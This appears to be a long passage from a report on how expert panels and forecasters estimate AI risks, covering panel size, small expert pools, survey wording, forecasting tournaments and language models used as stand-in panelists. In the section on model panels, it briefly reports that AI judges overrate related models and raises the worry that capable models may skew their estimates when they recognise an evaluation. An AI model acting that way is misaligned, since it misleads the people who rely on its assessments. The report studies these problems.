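Researchers can also ask each expert to approach the same question in several ways. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) studied judgements of how strongly two quantities are correlated. Adding experts and adding methods could both improve accuracy, again with diminishing returns. Adding methods may be useful when no more experts are available, although a second method won't correct a false belief that affects an expert's answers under both methods.

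Manyara and colleagues tested how many people a Delphi panel needs if another panel of the same size is to give similar answers. They took first-round ratings from three large medical surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 participants. For each panel size from 20 upwards, they drew 1,000 random panels and checked how many of the survey items had the same median as in the full group:

| Size of the smaller panel | Average share of medians that matched |
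|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 40 | 76% |
| 60 | 81% |
| 200 | 90% |

Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants for a panel that combines several professions or interest groups, and suggest that 20 to 30 may be enough for a single group. They chose 80% as their standard for high replicability. Going from 80 people to 160 raised replicability by only three percentage points, and a team that needed nine out of ten medians to match would want about 200 people.

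The panels in these surveys rated items on scales of nine or ten points, where a median can easily shift by one, so medians on the MIT study's five-point scale would probably match more often. But Manyara and colleagues expect that panels need to be larger when consensus is harder to reach, as it likely is for AI risks. In the MIT study, 20 of the 24 risks had at least 60 self-declared experts at the start. The exceptions were toxic content, the devaluation of human effort, AI welfare and environmental harm.

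In the same resampling, small panels typically reached consensus on about as many items as large ones, but the number varied much more among small panels. A team that runs a single panel of 20 can't tell whether its result is typical.

Akins and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that about 23 experts are enough. Their panel of 23 American specialists in healthcare quality rated 54 items from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). The researchers then drew sets of 1,000 and 2,000 new panels of 23 from the same answers, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. The average ratings hardly changed, so they concluded that the panel's results were stable.

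This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. Panels drawn from 23 people's answers will on average have the same mean as those 23 people, whatever other specialists think. For the first item, the panel's mean was 3.64, with a 95% interval from 3.39 to 3.88. After 1,000 draws, the reported interval was 3.63 to 3.65. It narrowed only because the computer drew so many panels, and a million draws would have narrowed it further without adding another expert. The original interval, about a quarter of a point either way, is a better guide to what 23 people can establish. Manyara and colleagues add that the panelists had similar training, so the result may not apply to more varied groups.

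### A small panel or a small pool?

Ten experts may be a tiny part of a large field or almost everyone who can answer the question. The intervals above assume a large field. When a panel includes much of its pool, sampling error is smaller, and statisticians correct for this by multiplying the standard error by:

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

When a panel of n people is drawn at random from a pool of N, the usual standard error is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). If 10 of 12 qualified people answer, this factor is √(2/11), so the error shrinks to about 43% of its usual size. If 10 of 1,000 answer, the error stays above 99% of its usual size.

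For a pool of 12 experts, the range can be worked out without statistics. If 8 of the 10 who answered agree, only two opinions are missing, so agreement in the whole pool must be between 8 out of 12 (67%) and 10 out of 12 (83%). For a large pool, the range is 49% to 94%. If the last two experts also answered, there would be no sampling error.

All 12 experts could still be wrong. Suppose they are the only people who have tested whether an unreleased AI model can help make a pathogen, and they all used the same laboratory exercise. If the exercise was too easy, they will all overestimate the danger, and surveying all 12 will give a precise measure of a mistaken belief. The correction for a small pool helps to show what the experts believe, but not whether they are right.

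Each refusal also matters more when the pool is small. At the MIT study's response and completion rates, a pool of 12 would provide about two panelists. The people who don't answer may differ from those who do, for example because an employer's confidentiality rules keep them from discussing what they know.

The two smallest panels in the MIT study may be small for different reasons. Many engineers and environmental scientists can measure the electricity and water that data centres use, but few of them work on AI risk. The 34 raters for environmental harm therefore probably came from a large pool, and wider recruitment could have enlarged the panel. AI welfare is a much newer subject, and its 48 raters may have been a larger share of the people who study it. Nobody can check this, because Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate how many experts there are for each risk.

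### Who counts as an expert

The size of a pool depends on how the organisers define an expert. Saeri and colleagues counted people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" related to harms from AI, and let those who qualified decide which risks they knew well. The pool for transparency may therefore include both researchers who examine the inner workings of AI models and lawyers who study when a company must explain a decision. If the question were whether researchers can reliably detect deception inside a model, many of the 163 might no longer qualify.

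Akins and colleagues defined experts much more strictly. Their panel was to build a patient safety tool based on the criteria of the Malcolm Baldrige award, an American prize for well-run organisations. They looked for people such as the award's examiners, or senior managers of hospitals that had won or applied for it, and found that only about 100 people in the country qualified. These people were hard to reach because the names of applicants were confidential. The panel included almost a quarter of them, which reduces sampling error by only about 12%.

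A strict definition of "expert" keeps out people who would be guessing, but it can also remove disagreement before the survey begins. Specialists who thought the Baldrige criteria were a poor basis for patient safety were unlikely to become examiners for the award. Similarly, few people who think AI risk is mostly hype will spend two years working on it, so the MIT study's entry rules probably left out many of the strongest sceptics. Akins and colleagues argue that similar training allows a small panel to give reliable results. Similar training does make answers more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

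A loose definition of "expert" brings in more varied views, so the panel needs to be larger. In one of the surveys that Manyara and colleagues resampled, panels of 80 reproduced 86% of the medians for clinicians and for methodologists, but only 73% for researchers, a group that combined epidemiologists with people who run trials. If "AI expert" covers philosophers, security engineers and civil servants, a panel size that works for one profession may be too small for all of them together.

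## What should be concluded when too few experts are available?

If only five people will answer questions about a risk, many organisers would report "no consensus" or leave the risk out of the ranking. Readers could easily take either as a sign that the risk is minor.

### Four results that readers can confuse

Suppose experts rate how serious a risk is from 1 to 5. The survey can end in four ways:

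| Result | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the risk is high | 42 of 50 answer 4 or 5 | Most of the field considers it serious |
| Agreement that the risk is low | 42 of 50 answer 1 or 2 | Most of the field considers it minor |
| Disagreement | 25 of 50 answer 4 or 5, and 25 answer 1 or 2 | The field is divided |
| Insufficient panel | 4 of 5 answer 4 or 5 | Little about the field |

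"No consensus" can mean that experts disagree or that hardly anyone answered. Saeri and colleagues never had to report an insufficient panel, since every risk met their minimum number of ratings. But having enough raters doesn't guarantee a usable result. The questions about AI welfare didn't produce one, even though 48 experts claimed to know the subject.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care, distinguishes a finding against a service from insufficient evidence. It gives a service the grade D if it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. According to its *Grade Definitions*, it issues an "I statement" when the evidence is lacking, poor or conflicting. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023), an article for family doctors, stresses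 that an I statement is not a recommendation against the service. But a doctor can't tell from the letter alone whether the studies conflict or hardly exist.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) makes a similar distinction for animal studies. Under the definitions reproduced in GreenFacts' *IARC degrees of evidence*, evidence is "inadequate" if the studies can't show either that a substance causes cancer or that it doesn't. Evidence that a substance doesn't cause cancer requires adequate studies in at least two species. Perfetti and Smith (2019) counted 499 agents that IARC had called "not classifiable", which doesn't mean it had found them safe. They counted only one, a chemical used to make nylon, that it had called "probably not carcinogenic".

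### Why a shortage of experts is not reassuring

A shortage of experts does not suggest that a risk is small, because large risks don't reliably attract experts soon after they appear. The number of experts depends heavily on how old a subject is and who pays for work on it. Nobody has ten years' experience of a kind of AI system that came out last year. A neglected subject can stay short of experts for much longer, because few people can afford to specialise in it without grants or jobs, and without specialists nobody produces the findings that might attract grants.

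Many AI questions also require knowledge of two fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Participants said that meaningful estimates need people who know both AI development and a field such as cyberattacks, but that few specialists in such fields know enough about AI development. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, which should ease this shortage.

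Even a large profession may supply very few panelists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, and nine took part. The workload may be one reason, since completing a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

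A shortage of experts on a danger can be mildly reassuring if many researchers once studied it, found nothing and moved on. But those researchers would have left papers, which would be much better evidence than the shortage itself. Without such papers, a panel with too few experts should leave a reader's estimate of the risk about where it was before the survey.

### What four experts out of five can establish

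Suppose four of five experts call a risk serious, and a reader wants to know whether more than two thirds of all qualified people would agree. A sampling interval gives a range for the share who would agree, while Bayes's theorem gives the probability that this share is above two thirds, which is easier to use in a decision.

Let θ be the share of the pool that would call the risk serious. A reader who has no idea what θ is can start from a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that θ is above two thirds is then one in three. If k of n experts call the risk serious, the probability of each value of θ becomes proportional to:

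θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For four out of five, the share of this curve's area that lies above two thirds is:

1 − 6 × (2/3)⁵ + 5 × (2/3)⁶ = 0.65

Five experts have therefore raised the probability from 33% to 65%. Other panels give these results:

| Experts who call the risk serious | Uniform prior | Prior that expects divided opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 91% | 80% |
| 8 of 10 | 77% | 68% |
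| 40 of 50 | 98% | 97% |

The right-hand column is calculated as if one more expert had already said yes and another had said no, which makes divided pools more likely than unanimous ones. This lowers the result for 4 of 5 by 12 points and the result for 40 of 50 by only one. With five experts, the conclusion depends a good deal on what the reader assumed beforehand.

The size of the pool of experts matters much less. If only 12 people are qualified, the uniform prior gives a 66% chance that at least nine of them would call the risk serious.

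The calculation assumes that the experts answered independently, understood the question in the same way and, most importantly, resemble those who didn't answer. Suppose people who consider the risk serious are twice as likely to answer. If two thirds of the pool consider it serious, then four fifths of the panel will tend to do so. With 40 of 50 panelists agreeing, the chance that over two thirds of the pool agree would then be slightly less than 50%, instead of 98%. When only a fifth of the people invited take part, as in the MIT study's direct invitations, a difference like this could easily go unnoticed.

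A team can use the same calculation to choose a verdict. It might declare agreement only if there is at least a 95% chance that over two thirds of the pool share the view, and disagreement only if there is at least a 95% chance that neither side has two thirds. Under this rule, the team needs at least seven experts to establish agreement, even if all of them agree. An even split among 50 experts would establish disagreement, but an even split among ten would not, because there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the pool leans at least two to one in one direction. Even 50 experts can be too few, since a vote of 33 to 17 is too close to two thirds to establish either verdict.

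### A template for reporting a small panel

A verdict of "insufficient" with no further information frustrates people who have to act. Doctors complained about how often the US Preventive Services Task Force gave this answer, and the task force responded with a plan to collect and publish more information alongside the verdict.

A report on a small AI panel could publish six items. In this invented example, a team asks how much current AI models help a trained biologist make a dangerous pathogen, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (decisively):

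| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number qualified | 12 people who have run such tests |
| Number asked | 12 |
| Number answering | 5 (four declined because of confidentiality agreements, and three didn't reply) |
| Full distribution | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
| Reasons | Three of the four high raters rely on the same laboratory exercise, which the low rater considers too easy |
| Verdict | Insufficient panel |

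A reader can work out from this that between 4 and 11 of the 12 would give a rating of 4 or 5, without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. Judging by the reasons given, the four high ratings may rest on as few as two pieces of evidence. The team can't claim that experts agree, but it can say that at least four qualified people believe the models help a lot, that most of them rely on one exercise, and that someone should repeat that exercise with harder tasks.

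*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* draws a limited conclusion of this kind. It examines worms (programs that spread from computer to computer) that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. In a pilot survey, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made it much easier to write "elite exploits", which can take over widely used software without anyone clicking on a link. Under that assumption, the median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The researchers stress that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. They conclude that AI companies should test their models for this ability and consider safeguards if they find it, but they don't recommend a particular safeguard because the experts disagreed about which would work best.

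### Recruiting from neighbouring fields

The obvious way to enlarge a small panel is to invite people who know part of the subject. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both groups expected these abilities to arrive in 2030 at the earliest, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that AI systems already had some of them.

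The biologists were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't discredit their estimate of its effects. Organisers can therefore ask biologists what would happen if an AI system had some ability, and ask AI researchers when a system is likely to have it. Adding an outsider may also raise the effective number of experts more than adding another insider, because outsiders tend to rely on different sources. It is less clear whether generalist forecasters can judge very technical steps. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether such forecasters could usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps at one stage of a cyberattack.

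### Merging risks or splitting them up

Merging categories takes less work than recruiting more experts. A team could combine a risk that has ten raters with one that has forty. If the ten put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the forty put it at 20%, the merged average is 16.4%. This is not a good estimate of either risk, and the panel of 50 makes it look more precise than it is.

MIT's categories are already broad. Saeri and colleagues point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both governments' autonomous weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. They accepted this breadth because finer categories would have overloaded the panel. Merging categories further is safe only if people who know one risk can also judge the other, and then the team could ask them about each risk separately instead.

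Splitting a question into parts lets people answer only the parts they know. Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from each type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage each successful attempt does. A police analyst may know the number of attackers and an insurer may know the damage, even if neither could estimate the total.

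However, the number of questions grows quickly. One ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 estimates per expert, and the team wanted a range and reasons for each. Errors can also multiply, so if each of the four numbers is twice what it should be, the total is 16 times too high. Most current models treat the parts as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They add that fine detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and that a total may be too low because nobody can model every scenario.

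A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if researchers described an AI system to them and asked for the yearly risk. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, cited the cost of experts' time as a practical constraint and wasn't confident that a coarser approach would do better. A team with time for a few more questions could ask experts to estimate both the total risk and the parts used to calculate it. A large gap between the estimated and calculated totals would show that the experts had overlooked something or that the model was incomplete.

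### Longer interviews with fewer people

A long interview can reveal mistakes that a questionnaire would miss. Saeri and colleagues found the problem with their threshold for catastrophic losses when they had experts think aloud while answering in a pilot test. Interviews might also have helped with SaferAI's panel of nine. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Another gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. Each of these estimates had a weight of one ninth in the panel's average.

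The number of interviews a team needs depends on what the interviews are for. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) asked two panels of six senior specialists to rate and explain well over 100 statements each about fitness training. By the sixth expert, they had stopped finding new themes in the explanations, which qualitative researchers call saturation. Six people may therefore be enough to collect most of the arguments in an established field.

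A panel with too few experts cannot show how common each view is. Speed and Metwally require 75% agreement and shared reasons for "strong consensus", so a panel of six can reach it when five experts agree. But if five of six agree, a uniform prior implies only a 74% chance that more than two thirds of the wider pool do. None of the four verdicts in their scheme is for a panel that is too small.

### Language models as stand-in panelists

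Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer in minutes and can make thousands of estimates, so several teams have tried using them in place of experts. To be useful, a model has to give answers close to those of good human experts and also add information that those answers lack, and it could do well on one of these and badly on the other.

Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented expert profiles and compared its estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of their nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps grew when the team multiplied the estimates together, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. The model also sometimes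 estimated, illogically, that attackers would gain less from an AI system that could solve harder problems, even though that system could solve all the easier ones too.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of AI models to repeat three human studies, including one by SaferAI to which Fritz had contributed. In another, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel of GPT-5.1 profiles was 5.0 points from the human panel with the higher estimates, and a panel of Claude Opus 4.1 profiles was 12.8 points away. When human panels disagree this much, closeness to one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. In the third study, on sea level, both models' median estimates of the rise from melting ice by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human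 median.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested models on questions with known answers by asking them to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. When given the other agents' results, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, the predictions became much worse, and on two of the three tests they were negatively correlated with the actual success rates. The models evidently relied on what they knew about existing systems. This suggests that models may predict poorly when a risk has few experts because it is new, since they will have had little text about it to learn from.

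Models can look better on subjects with a large literature. Speed and Metwally found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published sources of expert consensus, on topics such as back pain and insomnia. They restricted the model to evidence that was public at the time of each study, but the conclusions may already have been in its training data.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test on business advice in which a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.715 with the average ratings of 16 human experts, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. This comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. If all pairs of experts were equally correlated, each expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15,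 which is still only about half the model's. A model that closely tracks the experts' average opinion is an inexpensive way to estimate that opinion, but it does not add another expert to the panel.

### Do model panels add independent information?

Giving one model five profiles is more like asking one expert five times than asking five experts, because changing the profile changes the answers very little. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after. The same profile on two different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after.

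Using several models helps, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of experts, nine models with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People did better by the same measure, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. These were language puzzles, so the correlation may be higher or lower for judgements of risk.

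Agreement among AI models is weak evidence that they are right, because models that share errors can easily agree. *PSI-Delphi*, by Khan and Prithula, proposes a panel of three chatbots that see one another's scores and revise their own until they agree closely enough. The paper presents the panel as a complement to human experts, useful for early work. But the stopping rule measures only whether the chatbots agree.

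AI risks raise a further problem because the models would be judging dangers from systems like themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges tended to overrate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may also give distorted estimates if they recognise that they are part of an evaluation. They add that policymakers may trust model estimates less than human ones, even when the models are equally accurate.

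These tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but they could still share errors if their developers train them on similar text. For now, models seem most useful for improving a human survey. When Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning about ransom payments, they found the question was ambiguous. Most of the profiles had started from the average payment across all attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A team could use a model to find such problems before taking up experts' time. It should report the model's estimates separately and not count them towards the number of experts.

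### Should anyone act on the word of five people?

Supporters of precaution argue that the response should depend on the stakes as well as on the number of experts. A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage it could prevent multiplied by how much it reduces the probability of that damage. Suppose testing a model for the ability to write elite exploits costs 5 million dollars and could help prevent a worm that does 10 billion dollars of damage. The test pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that worm by at least one in 2,000, and it doesn't take a large panel to find such a reduction plausible. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest that setting limits on risk may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

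Critics can object that this rewards speculation. Anyone can make a danger seem worth acting on by imagining enough damage, and when few people have studied the danger, few can contradict the claim. Money spent on such dangers can't be spent on reducing harms that are already happening, such as fraud.

Using upper bounds makes this problem worse. Suppose a regulator acts on a danger unless it can be 95% sure that fewer than a tenth of experts consider it serious. If all 50 experts on a panel dismiss the danger, the upper bound under a uniform prior is 6%, and the regulator does nothing. If a panel has only five experts and all of them dismiss it, the upper bound is 39%, and the regulator acts only because so few experts were available.

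But requiring a large panel before anyone acts would also create a bad incentive. A company that didn't want new rules could keep a risk poorly understood by denying researchers access to its models or forbidding its staff to answer surveys.

The critics' objection applies less to cheap, reversible measures, such as paying for better information. In the regulator's case, 28 experts who all dismissed the danger would be enough to bring the upper bound below a tenth. A speculative claim should also specify a testable route to harm. The study of worms did this by identifying elite exploits as the main obstacle for attackers. If AI models keep failing tests of whether they can write such exploits, the case for precautions weakens, however much damage a worm could do.

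Sometimes experts have the missing information but cannot share it. Four of the 12 people in the invented pathogen survey declined because of confidentiality agreements. If a government gave them a secure way to answer, the panel would nearly double in size.

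## How reliable are panel ratings compared with other methods?

A panel's answer can be unreliable in two ways. It might have been different if another panel had been asked, or if the same panel had been asked a slightly different question. It might also turn out to be wrong, even if panels give it consistently. Surveys of AI researchers are a good source on consistency, and forecasting tournaments are a good source on accuracy. There are almost no catastrophes to check forecasts against, so it also helps to know what we can learn from incident records, risk models, experiments and inspections.

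### The same question in other words

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups. If the groups are large, any big difference between their answers must come from the wording. One question asked how likely something was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

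| Possible cause | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such a bad outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group asked specifically about loss of control gave the higher median. Part of the reason may be that people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

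AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, regards these answers as similar and concludes in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics, that the 5% result holds up across the different wordings. That conclusion is fair if the question is whether most AI researchers dismiss the danger, but it is less reassuring for a result like the MIT study's, which depends on how many risks reach 10%.

Wording mattered much more for dates. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

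The answer format can have an even larger effect. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered with a percentage and about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered with odds. AI researchers handle probabilities more often than most people, but some may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely".

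Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for a different reason, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that existential threats were not the researchers' main worry. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily be more worried about disinformation, which is already here.

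### The people who don't answer

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 15% took part, compared with 4% in the London survey. Half of AI Impacts' respondents put extinction or something similar at 5% or more, but they make up only about 7.5% of the people invited. Those who didn't respond could be less worried or more worried, so the answers alone can't rule out a median far below or far above 5% among everyone invited.

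AI Impacts therefore looked for indirect evidence. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people left in protest at the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

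Among the groups that AI Impacts could compare, uneven participation biased the results in both directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often and gave higher probabilities of disaster.

Some researchers refuse such surveys because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they make up about a tenth of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. Even if all of that tenth would have put the risk below 5%, the share of the whole field putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 50% to about 46%. This assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, which is hard to check, and researchers who find all speculation about the future pointless probably ignored the invitation whatever it said about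 risk.

The MIT study is more exposed to this kind of bias because its panelists worked on AI risk and chose which risks to rate. The team could have asked panelists how worried they were before joining the field, or compared those who answered the first invitation with those who needed several reminders.

### Slowing down, stopping, or not going as fast as possible

Surveys about policy are just as sensitive to wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead.

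The rise from 40% to over 50% in a year and a half doesn't show that opposition has grown, because the two figures measure different opinions. Someone can reject development "as quickly as possible" and still be content with today's pace. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a permanent ban. To judge whether researchers have changed their minds, a reader needs the original questionnaire, the list of people invited and the response rate, and ideally answers from the same people to the same question at both times.

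The date of a survey matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security leaders about AI. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that several cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models happened after the survey closed, and is sure they would have influenced the results. The MIT panel gave its last answers in November 2025, and the same members might well answer the same questions differently now.

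### A tournament between experts and forecasters

Checking experts' accuracy requires comparing their answers with events, and it helps to have another group's answers for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters were generalists who had been among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting competitions.

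Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in teams that combined the two. Finally, each team could read another team's arguments. Prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments gave participants reasons to listen and to explain themselves. The organisers could score forecasts about the next few years once the dates had passed, but for questions about 2100 they could only compare the groups.

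On AI, the groups were far apart:

| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | about 2% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

In this tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction this century was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of that. Months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap. The introduction to the MIT study gives roughly 3% as the estimate of the tournament's "forecasters", but that was only the experts' median.

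Each group had good reasons to distrust the other. The experts may have chosen their subject because they were already worried. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which works well for elections and wars but helps little with a technology without precedent. Their track records also come from questions that resolved within months or a few years.

### When the short-term questions came due

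In 2025, the institute scored the questions whose dates had passed. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The participants most worried about long-term risks were also about as accurate as the least worried, so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's figures for 2100.

On AI, however, both groups badly underestimated progress. Across four tests of AI ability, experts gave the actual results about a 25% chance, and superforecasters about 10%. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

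Forecasters often score such answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect score is 0, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. On this question the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, so both did worse than if they had answered 50%. One question proves little, but four errors in the same direction suggest that the participants shared a mistaken idea of how fast AI would improve.

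The superforecasters' mistake about AI test results weakens their claim to be the safer guide on AI, but doesn't prove the experts right about catastrophes. Solving olympiad problems is not a step towards killing people, and someone could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about the consequences. The mistake does matter for forecasts that assumed dangerous abilities were a long way off.

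### The expert panel that answers every month

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters every month. Repeated surveys can show whether experts' opinions keep up with events.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists predicted what share of problems the best AI system would solve on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. From results published soon after the survey closed, including one by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

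In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to the white paper, nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when they expected a scenario of "rapid AI progress". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups revised the dates they had given before. Good forecasters revise when they see new evidence, so a single survey can be out of date within months.

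The white paper contains a useful result about repeatability. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The two parts add up:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' central estimates

If each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, and their central estimates also differ by a standard deviation of 10, the total standard deviation is √(100 + 100), or about 14. A survey that collects a single number from each person misses the uncertainty within each forecast, which is half of the total variance. A bigger panel reduces the chance that an unusual set of experts decided the result, but it doesn't make each expert any more certain.

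Even experienced pollsters can have trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, points out that the question instead asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

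An expert's forecast of how colleagues will vote can differ from the probability that the expert gives a scenario. An expert who is certain of moderate progress, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23% for rapid progress despite giving it no chance. The scenario that fits best may also fit badly. The institute agreed to make clear that the figures concern the best match. One advantage of asking about other people's future votes is that it gives a vague scenario an outcome that somebody can score.

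### Does the MIT panel agree with forecasters?

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks. They accept that their panel may be less well calibrated as a result, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But they write that the panel's figures are broadly consistent ("within an order of magnitude") with estimates from forecasting platforms, websites where people post probabilities for future events.

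An order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, is a loose standard for large probabilities. By that standard, the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be consistent with 2.2% on a platform. Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. Since 2.2% is well below that level, the two figures could lead to different decisions.

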